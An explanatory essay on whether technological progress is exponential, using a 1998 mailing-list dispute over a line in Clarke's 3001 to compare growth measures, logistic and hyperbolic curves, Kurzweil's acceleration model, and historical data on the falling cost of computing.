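# Would each era's people be overwhelmed by the next? Exponential technological progress and the singularity argument

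## The claim in Clarke's 3001 and the objection to it

Many writers on technology believe that it progresses exponentially, growing by roughly the same percentage in every equal period, so that each century brings more change than the one before. If so, someone who jumped from 2001 to 3001 ought to find the new world far stranger than someone who jumped from 1001 to 2001. A character in *3001: The Final Odyssey* (1997), a novel by the British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, takes the opposite view. In January 1998 a member of the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped that technology would transform human life, objected that exponential progress reverses the character's comparison. The exchange was a few short emails, but the belief in exponential progress also underlies the much better-known argument for a technological singularity, a supposed point at which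 technological change becomes too fast or too strange for unaided humans to follow.

### The novel and the broadcaster's line

*3001* closes a series that began with *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL kills the astronaut Frank Poole. A thousand years later, a spacecraft crew finds Poole's frozen body and doctors revive him. He wakes as a celebrity "in an age of peace and plenty" (Kirkus Reviews, *3001*). Much of the rest of the novel is a tour of wonders such as a habitat that encircles the Earth, genetically engineered velociraptors that work as gardeners, and the Braincap, a machine that lets the mind absorb information almost instantly (Publishers Weekly, *3001 the Final Odyssey*).

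Poole comes from roughly 2001, so the plot is one guess at how a visitor from that time would fare. The Braincap reminds him of Clarke's own maxim that sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. *Blest Be the Void That Binds* (1997), a review in Christianity Today, opens with this self-quotation and treats it as amusing. Poole copes, and the reviewer Steven Silver, in *3001*, thought he would probably have managed in the thirty-first century even without the help he gets. Silver counted this against the book, whose world he found "too similar in many ways to the world of 1997". He doubted, for instance, that a historian a thousand years from now would make specific references to *Star Trek*.

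The disputed line comes from a television programme that celebrates the new millennium in 3001. After the programme shows some people of 2001, the broadcaster remarks that they "would not feel as utterly overwhelmed in our age" as a visitor from 1001 would have felt in 2001. *Predicting the Future* (Yak Wax, 1998), the post that started the argument, quotes this sentence without any reason the broadcaster may give for it. The line is a character's remark during a celebration, but Clarke did take the book's technology seriously. When the book was published, he said in an email interview with Glenn Gaslin (*Sci-Fi Writer Optimist About Techno-Future*) that in his own work he always separated fact from "possible or plausible extrapolations".

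### The post of 2 January 1998

A list member using the pseudonym "Yak Wax" had just finished the novel. His central claim was that if progress is "truly exponential", a traveller from 2001 to 3001 would be several billion times more overwhelmed than one from 1001 to 2001. He gave no calculation for the figure.

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each equal period. The amounts added keep rising because the percentage applies to a larger base each time. The most convenient measure of this growth is the doubling time, which is constant. If the doubling time is *T*, then after a time *t* the quantity has multiplied by 2^(*t*/*T*). Something that grows at 7 per cent a year doubles about every ten years, so in a century it doubles about ten times and multiplies by about 1,000.

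Yak Wax supported the big claim by predicting that computers would be a million times more powerful in 20 years. Within 10 to 20 years, he thought, computers would overlay images on everything a person saw, which would look like magic to anyone alive in 1998. Later machines would serve the other senses too, and would read a user's voice and gestures while staying invisible. He also said that the internet was undermining local governments and that the world was sliding towards a "pre-anarchic state".

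Two replies came the same day. Damien Sullivan (1998), in *Re: Predicting the Future*, opened with "TechnoRapture alert" and challenged the arithmetic. He pointed out that a million-fold gain in 20 years would require computing power to double every year, whereas the usual statements of Moore's law had it doubling every 18 months or two years.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, made the original observation in 1965. Florida State University's *Moore's Law* notes that he was then counting components on a chip, and gives the popular version as a doubling of computer power every 18 months. These are not the same quantity, and the doubling time has moved around as well. Gregory Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION: Naive extrapolation*, an earlier message to the same list,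 recalled that Moore's first version had a doubling every 12 months. The choice matters a great deal over two decades:

| Doubling time | Growth in 20 years | Time to grow a million-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | about 1,050,000 times | 20 years |
| 18 months | about 10,300 times | 30 years |
| 2 years | about 1,000 times | 40 years |

So the million-fold forecast matches the 1965 rate, but it is 100 to 1,000 times higher than the rates people were quoting in 1998 would give. The mistake seems to have been common on the list. Six months later Dan Clemmensen, in *Re: The Singularity*, also expected "another factor of a million" from 20 years of Moore's law. How much computers actually improved over those 20 years is a separate question.

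Damien Sullivan's correction barely weakens the claim about 3001, however. Even with a two-year doubling time, a billion-fold gain takes only about 60 years, and the objection concerns a span of a thousand. His correction does show that the post handled its numbers casually. He also challenged its political claims, asking which local governments the internet was supposed to be undermining and suggesting that California might end up with stronger and more accountable government by embracing it.

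The other reply, from Dwayne (1998), in *Re: Predicting the Future*, focused on the traveller rather than the arithmetic. Dwayne answered "Maybe", but argued that modern people are familiar with change and to some extent comfortable with it, while change was rare in 1001. He added that people today, unlike those in 1001, expect the world to be wildly different in a thousand years. If that is right, the later traveller could meet vastly more change and still take it better. Dwayne offered no evidence that expecting change softens the shock, though psychologists can study the question. His argument is a possible defence of the broadcaster that does not require progress to slow down.

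### What the list meant by the singularity

Yak Wax said that Clarke's line would stand out to anyone "even vaguely familiar with the singularity". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised the term, and list members used it often and loosely. In July 1998 one of them, Bryan Moss, wrote that he was always hearing about the singularity and was not sure he understood it. In one version he had come across, it was a date when population growth apparently becomes infinite, which he thought stretched the statistics too far. Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, took such a result as a sign that the trends must soon change, fairly suddenly, "within 20 years or so".

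On that reading, an extrapolation stops working where it runs off to infinity. Yak Wax, by contrast, reads a definite quantity off the curve a thousand years ahead. Others on the list tied the singularity to minds greater than human ones. In a debate on Vinge's ideas that September, Hal Finney (1998) allowed that humans might be "as ants" to such minds, but added that ants can predict some of what humans do. So someone can believe in the singularity without thinking that a visitor to the far future would understand nothing.

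### Clarke's own earlier view

The broadcaster's line is odd coming from Clarke, because he had been telling audiences for decades that change was speeding up. *Arthur C Clarke and the futurist's inflection point* (Observational Epidemiology, 2018) quotes him warning, around 1964, that any forecast that sounds reasonable will look "ridiculously conservative" within 20 or at most 50 years. Silver makes much the same complaint about *3001*. In *Arthur C. Clarke Offers His Vision of the Future*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil credited Clarke with a keen understanding of accelerating progress but judged his near-term energy forecasts at least a decade too early.

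The fullest statement is a lecture Clarke gave at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) on 12 April 1970, which the institute's magazine printed the next month as Clarke (1970), *The Future Isn't What It Used to Be*. He claimed that the pace of technology was doubling every ten years, so that 2001 was "really as far off as the 1890's". He said that two possible developments would make any discussion of the future meaningless: contact with intelligent extraterrestrials, and the building of ultra-intelligent machines, which would "probably happen by the year 2001". The idea is close to what the Extropians later meant by the singularity, although no such machines had been built by 2001.

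Clarke's ten-year figure has a precedent. The historian Henry Adams, quoted by Florida State University, wrote in 1909 that the "progression of society" was a thousand times greater in 1900 than in 1800, which amounts to a doubling every ten years. Neither man explained how to measure such progress. If the pace had always doubled every decade, the 1970s alone would have brought as much change as all earlier history, and 2001 would have differed more from 1970 than 1970 did from the Stone Age. Clarke concluded much less than this, and presumably meant the figure as a rough description of recent decades.

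Elsewhere in the lecture, Clarke predicted that the average college graduate of the mid-twentieth century would one day be as lost as a Pilgrim father "dumped suddenly in Times Square during the rush hour". The Pilgrim would have crossed about 350 years. Clarke expected the graduate to be this lost "the day after tomorrow", which suggests a much shorter interval. By this comparison the later traveller fares worse, as Yak Wax would expect. But the graduate's trouble is mostly ignorance. Clarke was arguing for lifelong education in a world where half of what a man knows at 20 is no longer true at 40.

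Yet Clarke also singled out the decades around the 1890s, when piped water, indoor plumbing, gas cooking, electric light and the telephone transformed the home. He thought this had changed everyday life more than anything before it, and perhaps in some ways more than anything since. The only comparable advance he could name from the previous thousand years was glass windows. This at least begins a case for the broadcaster, because if the greatest change in ordinary life happened once, around 1900, the traveller from 1001 has to adjust to it while the traveller from 2001 is already used to its results. Clarke also made Dwayne's point in the lecture, that until about a century earlier people had assumed they would live much as their great-grandfathers had.

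### A different defence of the broadcaster

In *Life in the Fourth Millennium*, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked almost the same question: will the world of 3000 be as unthinkable to people today as the world of 2000 would have been to people a millennium ago? He thought not, because human nature will stay the same. Evolution is not pushing people towards greater intelligence, and he doubted that parents would accept the genetic redesign of the brain. Designers also have to fit their machines to human minds. Computers, for example, spread once they had windows and icons, which suit a primate that relies on sight and handles tools. Pinker expected crowds of people to still travel for Thanksgiving, even if they use transporter rooms to do it.

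The constancy of human nature is a good reason to expect the future to contain recognisable people with recognisable quarrels. But it does not fully support the broadcaster's claim, because human nature was just as constant between 1001 and 2001, and Pinker grants that the modern world would have been inconceivable to earlier generations. Constancy alone therefore cannot explain why the second jump should be easier than the first. Those who expect a singularity also deny the constancy, since they expect minds other than present human ones to run the future.

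### The objection as an argument

Yak Wax wrote down only the condition, that progress is exponential, and the conclusion. To get from computers to an overwhelmed traveller takes four premises:

1. **Computing grows exponentially.** Moore's law is the evidence. Damien Sullivan disputed how fast the growth was and did not dispute its shape.
2. **Technology as a whole follows computing.** The novel's traveller would meet space elevators, new food and new medicine as well as faster chips. The post assumes that all of this keeps pace, or at least that computing carries the rest along.
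3. **The growth lasts a millennium.** Moore's law was 33 years old in 1998. Even on the list this was contentious: Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, wrote that an endless continuation of the 18-month doubling was "not justified". He was no sceptic about rapid change. He called the same scenario pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in intelligence as opposed to speed.
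4. **Being overwhelmed scales with the amount of change.** A billion times as much change has to produce a billion times as much bewilderment, or something near it. Dwayne's reply and Pinker's essay both give reasons to doubt this.

The comparison also needs some account of the years from 1001 to 2001, for nearly all of which there were no computers to measure.

The figure of "several billion times" depends on every one of these premises. The weaker claim that the later traveller would be more overwhelmed, by some unstated margin, requires less. For example, growth could stop after two or three centuries and still leave more change between 2001 and 3001 than between 1001 and 2001. The failure of a premise would not prove the broadcaster right. His claim about which traveller has the harder time needs its own support, either from a slowdown in the changes that matter to ordinary life or from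 some difference between the travellers.

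## What exponential growth implies for the comparison of two millennia

Suppose that a single number, *L*, measures the level of technology in any year and grows exponentially from 1001 to 3001. This includes most of what Yak Wax assumed, but it does not settle which traveller faces the bigger change, because two reasonable ways to compare the eras give different answers.

### Differences and ratios

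The level of technology under exponential growth is

*L*(*t*) = *L*₀ · e^(*gt*)

where *t* is the number of years since 1001, *L*₀ is the level in 1001, *g* is the growth rate and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is 0.69/*g*.

The difference measure compares eras by how much *L* rose. Between 1001 and 2001, *L* rises by *L*₀(e^(1000*g*) − 1). Between 2001 and 3001, it rises by e^(1000*g*) times that amount, because it starts from a level e^(1000*g*) times higher. The ratio measure compares eras by how many times *L* multiplied, which is e^(1000*g*) for both millennia. The later traveller therefore crosses a much larger gap by the difference measure, as Yak Wax claimed, but the same gap as the earlier traveller by the ratio measure.

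How much larger the gap is depends entirely on the growth rate:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Later gain divided by earlier gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 693 years | 0.1% | 2.7 |
| 32 years | 2.2% | 3 billion |
| 20 years | 3.5% | 10^15 |
| 10 years | 7.2% | 10^30 |
| 2 years | 41% | 3 × 10^150 |
| 18 months | 59% | 5 × 10^200 |

"Several billion" corresponds to growth of about 2.2 per cent a year, far slower than the trends people had in mind in 1998. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) says that scientific knowledge doubles every 10 to 20 years and processor speed about every 18 months. At the computing rates, the factor becomes too large to make sense. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so it is hard to think of any property of a civilisation that could multiply by 10^150. Since a single exponential has to cover both millennia, that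 property would also have to grow by the same factor between 1001 and 2001. Yak Wax presumably used his number to mean "vastly more".

The factor also depends on what is counted. Suppose one person tracks the number of transistors on a square chip, and another tracks the number along one edge, which is the square root. Both see exponential growth in the same history, but the first finds the later gain 3 billion times larger than the earlier one, while the second finds it about 55,000 times larger. A third person who counted doublings would find the two gains equal, whether for the whole chip or for its edge, although the edge count doubles fewer times in each period.

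The difference measure strongly favours the later traveller. If technology multiplies by *M*₁ in the first millennium and by *M*₂ in the second, along a curve of any shape, the later gain divided by the earlier gain is *M*₁(*M*₂ − 1)/(*M*₁ − 1). When *M*₁ is large, this is very nearly *M*₂ − 1, so the later gain is bigger as long as technology more than doubles after 2001. Growth of 0.07 per cent a year would be enough. The broadcaster would be right by this measure only if technology almost stopped advancing for a thousand years, whereas he would be right by the ratio measure if its percentage growth rate were slightly lower than before 2001.

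### Hyperbolic and logistic curves

People who call progress exponential often have some other curve in mind. If the percentage growth rate itself rises, the growth is super-exponential, and the hyperbolic curve is the extreme case:

*L*(*t*) = *C*/(*t*c − *t*)

Here *t* is the calendar year, *C* is a constant and *t*c is a critical date. Each doubling halves the time left until that date. If the critical date is 2100, the level rises about 11-fold between 1001 and 2001, then about 11-fold again in the next 90 years, doubling by 2050 and again by 2075. In 2100 the formula reaches infinity. For 3001 it gives a meaningless negative number, so neither measure can compare the travellers. As Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* explains, Vinge took the word "singularity" from mathematics, where it applies when growth goes to infinity. An exponential never reaches infinity.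 Some historical data do resemble a hyperbola, including the population estimates that Heinz von Foerster's group fitted, according to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*.

Exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, is easy to confuse with hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Michael Bess takes Kurzweil to be saying that progress will double in 14 years, then again in seven, and so on for fifteen cycles, until a doubling takes about eight hours. Bess concludes that exponential trends become absurd when people project them indefinitely, but the series he describes is hyperbolic. The sum of its intervals approaches 28 years without reaching it, so the curve has a critical date 28 years away. His broader point, that real growth eventually exhausts whatever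 feeds it, applies to both curves.

A curve that allows for exhaustion is the logistic:

*L*(*t*) = *K*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*m)))

*K* is the ceiling, *r* is the initial growth rate and *t*m is the midpoint, the date when the level reaches half the ceiling and growth starts to slow in absolute terms. If *r* is 0.02 a year and *t*m is 2200, the level is a minute fraction of the ceiling in 1001, 1.8 per cent of it in 2001 and practically all of it in 3001.

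By the difference measure, the later traveller still has the harder time, since the gain after 2001 is about 53 times the gain before it. By the ratio measure, the earlier traveller does, since technology multiplies by about 480 million before 2001 and by only about 54 afterwards. Both parties to the original dispute could therefore cite this curve without making a mistake in arithmetic.

Moving the midpoint changes only one of these results. If the midpoint came before 2001, more than half of all growth, past and future, would have happened by that year, and the broadcaster would win by the difference measure too. He wins by the ratio measure wherever the midpoint lies, because a logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls throughout.

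### Why an exponential has no knee

People often think the biggest changes lie just ahead because the curve appears to be turning upwards now. *singularity is near* (2005), a blog post on Kurzweil's argument, quotes his claim that exponential growth begins almost unnoticeably but becomes "explosive and profoundly transformative" beyond the knee of the curve. The post objects that exponential curves have no knees.

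The objection is correct because moving *s* years along an exponential multiplies every value by the same constant, e^(*gs*), so relabelling the vertical axis restores the same picture. At 2.2 per cent a year, a curve plotted from 1001 to 2001 gains half its height in the last 32 years and nine-tenths of it in the last 105. The position of the apparent bend depends on where the chart ends. This chart looks flat until around 1900 and then shoots up, while on a chart of the same curve from 501 to 1501 the rise seems to start around 1400.

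In 2006, the technology writer Kevin Kelly used this to argue, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, that the singularity is a "traveling mirage". He reasoned that if the singularity is the near-vertical stretch at the end of an exponential chart, it will appear at whatever date the chart ends. Someone drawing the chart in 1800 would have thought the singularity was happening then, and people drawing it in 3006 will think it is happening in their own time.

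Some of Kelly's evidence, however, comes from a different sort of chart, Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity", which plots the intervals between major events against time before the present, with both axes logarithmic. Kelly noted that when the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, it implied that the singularity was already happening. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called this extension "utterly invalid", and he seems right. An exponential makes a straight line only when the time axis is linear. A logarithmic axis that measures time back from today can never reach today, so a line of shrinking intervals on it will always appear to reach zero at the present. Kelly's argument works against a plain exponential but doesn't rule out a true hyperbola, whose critical date stays fixed as observers approach it.

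Kurzweil agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but argued that its consequences do not. The Arpanet, the precursor of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 in successive years, and only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three doublings took the internet from 10 million computers to 80 million and transformed the world. The ratio was 8 both times, but the difference was 70,000 the first time and 70 million the second.

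This is a good but limited reply, because the growth curve alone doesn't produce its turning point. Eighty million computers matter because there are only a few billion people to connect. A quantity can therefore have a knee relative to something fixed, such as the human population or the hours in a day. The comparison then depends on which side of 2001 the important thresholds lie, which the growth rate doesn't determine. If most of them came with piped water, electric light and the telephone, as Clarke half suggested in 1970, only the earlier traveller crosses them.

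### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

The physicist Theodore Modis locates the knee by assuming that growth has a ceiling. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he holds that every exponential in a real growth process is part of a logistic curve, and that it starts to look explosive no later than about 13 per cent of the way to the ceiling. In his chapter *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he estimates that about one order of magnitude of growth remains after Kurzweil's knee. If that applied to technology as a whole from 2001, it would multiply about tenfold by 3001. The absolute gain would be about nine times that of the previous millennium, but the growth ratios would still strongly support the broadcaster.

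The difficulty is in knowing the ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain the problem with the equation behind the logistic curve, which in the notation used here is

d*L*/d*t* = *r* (1 − *L*/*K*) *L*

When *L* is small compared with *K*, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the equation reduces to exponential growth. Early data therefore determine the growth rate well but contain almost no information about the ceiling or the midpoint. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) reports the same result for models of tumour growth, where simulated measurements from the first five days were enough to estimate the growth rate but not the final size.

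The logistic example above shows how severe this problem is. The curve's growth rate is 2 per cent a year in 1001 and still 1.96 per cent in 2001. A second logistic curve, with a ceiling ten times higher and a midpoint 115 years later, starts out identically. By 2001 both have multiplied hundreds of millions of times, but their levels differ by only 1.7 per cent, and nobody can measure "technology" nearly that accurately. After 2001, the first curve still has a 54-fold rise to come and the second a rise of more than 530-fold.

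Three perfect measurements would determine a logistic curve, but Sandberg and colleagues point out that this helps only if the process is logistic. They construct a family of S-shaped curves that are purely exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Even infinitely many perfect measurements before that point could not determine the ceiling. They also fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it unfolded. Until the epidemic reached its true midpoint, the estimated midpoint tended to fall close to the date of the forecast. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to a rising trend is thus likely to find that the slowdown is just beginning, much as someone who looks at an exponential is likely to place its knee in the recent past.

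*Ecology of the Anthropocene* recounts that the biologist Raymond Pearl and others predicted a series of ceilings on world population in the twentieth century, and that the population passed each one without a pause. Pearl and Lowell Reed had also allowed for growth in successive logistic steps, each beginning before the last had levelled off. According to *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth*, this pattern described the United States up to 1930, after which the population grew considerably faster.

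A current dispute over AI has the same structure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system completes half the time, based on how long they take humans. In 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading systems and estimated that its midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They accept that data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or a logistic curve. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, puts their fit at the top of a list of slowdowns that forecasters declared too early, citing the next system released.

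The two sides also measured error differently. METR fitted the logarithm of task length, in effect using the ratio measure, so every doubling counts equally. Ge and colleagues fitted the lengths themselves, in effect using the difference measure, so the last few large values dominate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of newer data, found that exponential, super-exponential and levelling-off curves fit about equally well. Between 2031 and 2033, the exponential curve reaches tasks that would take a person 125 years, while the levelling-off curve almost never reaches them. If a few years of fairly careful measurement leave this much uncertain, a trend that was 33 years old in 1998 could not be strong evidence about the year 3001.

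### Which measure fits human experience

The broadcaster was talking about how a visitor would feel, so the right measure is the one that tracks feelings. There is an old result in psychology that favours ratios. In the nineteenth century Ernst Weber found that the smallest change people notice in a stimulus, such as a weight in the hand, is a roughly constant fraction of the stimulus already there. Gustav Fechner added the assumption that every barely noticeable step feels equally large, and concluded that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus:

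*S* = *c* · ln(*I*/*I*₀)

In the Weber–Fechner law, *S* is the strength of the sensation, *I* the intensity of the stimulus, *I*₀ the weakest intensity a person can detect and *c* a constant. If the level of technology acts like a stimulus, an exponential rise feels like steady change, and each traveller experiences a jump of *c* × 1000*g* rather than a factor of billions. In the logistic example, the earlier traveller's jump is about five times the later one's, a much smaller contrast than the one between the growth factors themselves, 480 million and 54.

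Many psychologists prefer Stevens's power law to the logarithm. Under this law, sensation grows as a power of the stimulus, and the power differs between senses; for the brightness of a light it is around one third. With that power, an exponential with a factor of 3 billion would make the later traveller's jump about 1,400 times larger, so Yak Wax would again be right about the direction. Nobody has measured the corresponding power for technology, and it isn't clear that there is one.

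Both laws come from experiments in which people judge stimuli of a single kind, within the range their senses can handle. Social change has no agreed unit of intensity, and much of it consists of new kinds of things, such as the telephone. Weber's finding that people judge a change against what they are used to seems the part most likely to apply to social change. The traveller from 2001 starts from a higher level, which should soften the shock even if he has never thought about progress. Dwayne made a separate point on the mailing list about being used to change and expecting more of it.

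Differences still matter, because a visitor has to learn new things one at a time, and if 3001 contains a billion times as many of them, the list is a billion times longer. But the residents of 3001 would not know most of the list either. A visitor is more likely to notice the share of the things around him that he does not recognise. If old things stay in use and he comes across things at random, that share is 1 − 1/*M*, where *M* is the multiplication since he left home. The share depends only on this ratio and can't exceed 100 per cent. Under the logistic curve, the later traveller would fail to recognise about 98 per cent of what he met, and the earlier one practically everything. If technology merely doubled after 2001, the later traveller would recognise half of what he saw, even though the difference in technology would be as large for him as for the earlier traveller.

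## The growth of computing power and how long it can last

Two of the premises behind Yak Wax's objection are that computing power grows exponentially and that this growth lasts until 3001. Computing is the easiest part of technology to test for such growth, because people have needed arithmetic for thousands of years and its speed and price can be measured.

### From the counting board to the microprocessor

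*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) provides the longest record of computing speeds and prices. It covers 253 devices, from mechanical adding machines to the personal computers of 2006. The economist William Nordhaus measured their performance relative to a person with a pencil, who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. He compared addition times for the oldest machines and used benchmarks, which are standard sets of demanding tasks, for modern ones. He thinks his index probably understates the progress, because modern computers also do things that no clerk could do at any price.

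Between 1850 and 2006 the speed of computation rose about 2 trillion-fold, and its cost fell about 7 trillion-fold after inflation. The growth averaged roughly 20 per cent a year but was very uneven. Before the Second World War the best machines were only 10 to 100 times faster than a clerk, and they improved by around 3 per cent a year, about as fast as productivity in the rest of the economy. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), an earlier draft, estimated the gain over the century before the war at perhaps tenfold. A statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, give or take a few years. The cost of a computation halved about every 1.9 years from 1945 to 1980, and about every 1.1 years after 1980.

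A traveller from 1001 would have known the counting board, which Europeans used until the Napoleonic era. Nordhaus estimates that inventors built fewer than 100 working calculators before 1800. Nearly all the growth in computing between 1001 and 2001 came after 1944, so a single exponential curve describes that millennium badly.

### Kurzweil's 49 machines and his model

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, read a similar history as one smooth, accelerating curve. He claims that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, and his main evidence is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers. For each machine he plotted price-performance, the computing speed that $1,000 buys after adjusting for inflation. He found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was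 writing. The trend ran through five kinds of hardware, which he calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, the only one that Moore's law describes.

He explained the acceleration with a small model. Let *V* be the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge:

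*V* = *C*₁ · *W*

Computers also help engineers to design better computers, so he assumes that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to *V*:

d*W*/d*t* = *C*₂ · *V*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *C*₁*C*₂ · *W*. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current level, so its growth is exponential, and computing speed grows with it. Kurzweil calls this result a "regular Moore's Law".

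It has a constant doubling time, however, and his chart shows doubling times that shorten. He therefore adds *N*, the amount people spend on computation, which grows exponentially at its own rate *n*. More spending means more machines at work, and so faster learning:

d*W*/d*t* = *C*₂ · *N* · *V* = *C*₁*C*₂ · e^(*nt*) · *W*

Kurzweil's printed solution has the form *W* = *C*₁*C*₂ · (*C*₃^(*C*₆*t*))^(*C*₇*t*), and he describes it as a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. This is a mistake. Raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so the formula reduces to *C*₃ raised to *C*₆*C*₇*t*². Its growth rate rises only in a straight line. Solving the equation properly gives

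*W* = *W*₀ · exp[(*C*₁*C*₂/*n*)(e^(*nt*) − 1)]

where *W*₀ is the knowledge at the start and exp means e raised to the bracketed power. This is a true double exponential, so Kurzweil's assumptions do imply what he says they imply, and only his algebra is wrong.

The model's assumptions are more doubtful than its algebra. Kurzweil calls it conservative to assume that speed is proportional to knowledge, because separate inventions multiply each other's effects. But if speed rose with the square of knowledge, growth would already be hyperbolic in the first version of the model. If speed rose with the square root, because each discovery helped less than the one before, knowledge would grow only as the square of time. Exponential growth is the boundary between these cases, and Kurzweil gives no measurement showing that computing falls there. The acceleration also depends on rising spending, and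 if spending (*N*) levels off, the model returns to ordinary exponential growth.

The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century data does have the double-exponential form:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's curve implies that $1,000 bought 2.5 billion calculations a second in 2000, which is reasonable. For 1900 it gives one calculation every 28 hours, which looks much too slow. Nordhaus reproduces a 1909 test in which a clerk with a Burroughs adding machine worked six times faster than by hand, taking a little over a second for each of Nordhaus's standard additions. Even if the machine had cost $100,000 in modern money, $1,000 would have bought an addition every two minutes. Starting too low makes Kurzweil's curve climb too fast, which may be part of the reason why he found rapid growth before 1945 and Nordhaus found hardly any.

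The formula gives a number with about 4.26 million digits for 3001, when computing power would be doubling every three minutes. The *t*² curve that Kurzweil printed by mistake gives a number with about 1,300 digits, if it matches his fitted curve in 1900 and 2000 and has the same growth rate in 2000. Nobody could choose between the two curves with much confidence from the twentieth-century data, and neither number could describe a real machine.

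### The end of the acceleration

If Kurzweil's model were right, doubling times should have kept shrinking after 2001. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 for central processing units (CPUs), the main chips in ordinary computers. It matched benchmark scores, mostly from high-end servers, to chip prices. The table converts these results and Nordhaus's into halving times for the cost of computing, and compares them with the doubling time of Kurzweil's curve at each period's midpoint.

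| Period | Measured halving time of cost | Kurzweil's curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1945 | no clear fall (Nordhaus) | 3.2 years (in 1920) |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years (Nordhaus) | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years (Nordhaus) | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years (Nordhaus) | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years (Nordhaus) | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years (Nordhaus) | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years (Nordhaus) | 1.2 years |
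| 2000–2005 | 1.5 years (Coyle and Hampton) | 1.2 years |
| 2005–2015 | 3.4 years (Coyle and Hampton) | 1.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | 21 years (Coyle and Hampton) | 1.0 year |

Nordhaus priced whole computers and Coyle and Hampton priced chips, so the two series do not join exactly. Even so, the measured rates vary irregularly, unlike the smooth curve. Kurzweil was writing towards the end of the two fastest decades on record, which he could easily have mistaken for evidence of a general law of acceleration.

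The 21-year figure averages four benchmarks whose results differ widely. For integer arithmetic with many tasks running at once, the cost still halved every six years or so. For single tasks in floating-point arithmetic, which scientific programs use, the estimated cost rose. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users, as well as the shortages after 2020, may have pushed up prices. The cost of computing fell faster on graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations in parallel and now do most AI computing. It halved every 2.1 years until 2015 and every 3.7 years from then until 2022.

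An important cause of the slowdown was the end of Dennard scaling around 2004. Under Dennard scaling, when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by a factor *s*, its capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, also falls by *s*, and it can switch *s* times faster. Its power use is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency, so it falls by *s*². Since *s*² times as many transistors now fit on the same area, the chip uses no more power than before. For decades this gave engineers both more transistors and faster ones. Eventually they could not lower the voltage further without letting too much current leak through transistors that were switched off. Faster chips would have overheated, so clock speeds stalled. Manufacturers instead put several processors, or cores, on each chip, but extra cores speed up only work that a program can split among them.

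Dennard scaling also helps explain why so many people around 2000 expected computers to double in power every year. Kurzweil reasoned that transistor counts doubled every two years and that the smaller circuits ran twice as fast, so power quadrupled in that time. Ideal Dennard scaling makes circuits only 1.4 times as fast with each doubling of the transistor count, so better chip designs presumably supplied the rest of the speed-up. After 2004, most of the speed gain from each doubling disappeared.

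### The million-fold forecast of 1998

Yak Wax's million-fold forecast required a doubling every year, and Damien Sullivan was right that transistor counts were growing more slowly. But by Nordhaus's measure, the cost of computing was halving about once a year in the 1990s. His rate for the years after 1995, continued for 20 years, would have produced a gain of about 190,000 times, and his rate for 1985–1995 would have produced a gain of nearly 3 million times. The forecast was a fair extrapolation of the recent past, though Yak Wax didn't justify it that way.

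It still failed. Nordhaus's rate for 1998–2000 and Coyle and Hampton's rates from then on imply that the CPU power a dollar bought rose about 280-fold from 1998 to 2018, or about 1,100-fold on the most favourable benchmark. The first gain is below what doubling every two years would give, and the second is close to it.

Other measures show faster growth. According to the data website HumanProgress, the price of a gigaflop (a billion floating-point operations a second) fell from $956 in 2000 to $0.03 in late 2017, a factor of about 32,000. If computing power per dollar had doubled every year, the factor would have been around 185,000. The fastest supercomputer in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking, ran at 1.34 trillion operations a second in November 1997 and 93,000 trillion in November 2017, about 70,000 times faster. Much of that gain came from using more processors, which increases a machine's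 power more than it lowers the cost of each calculation.

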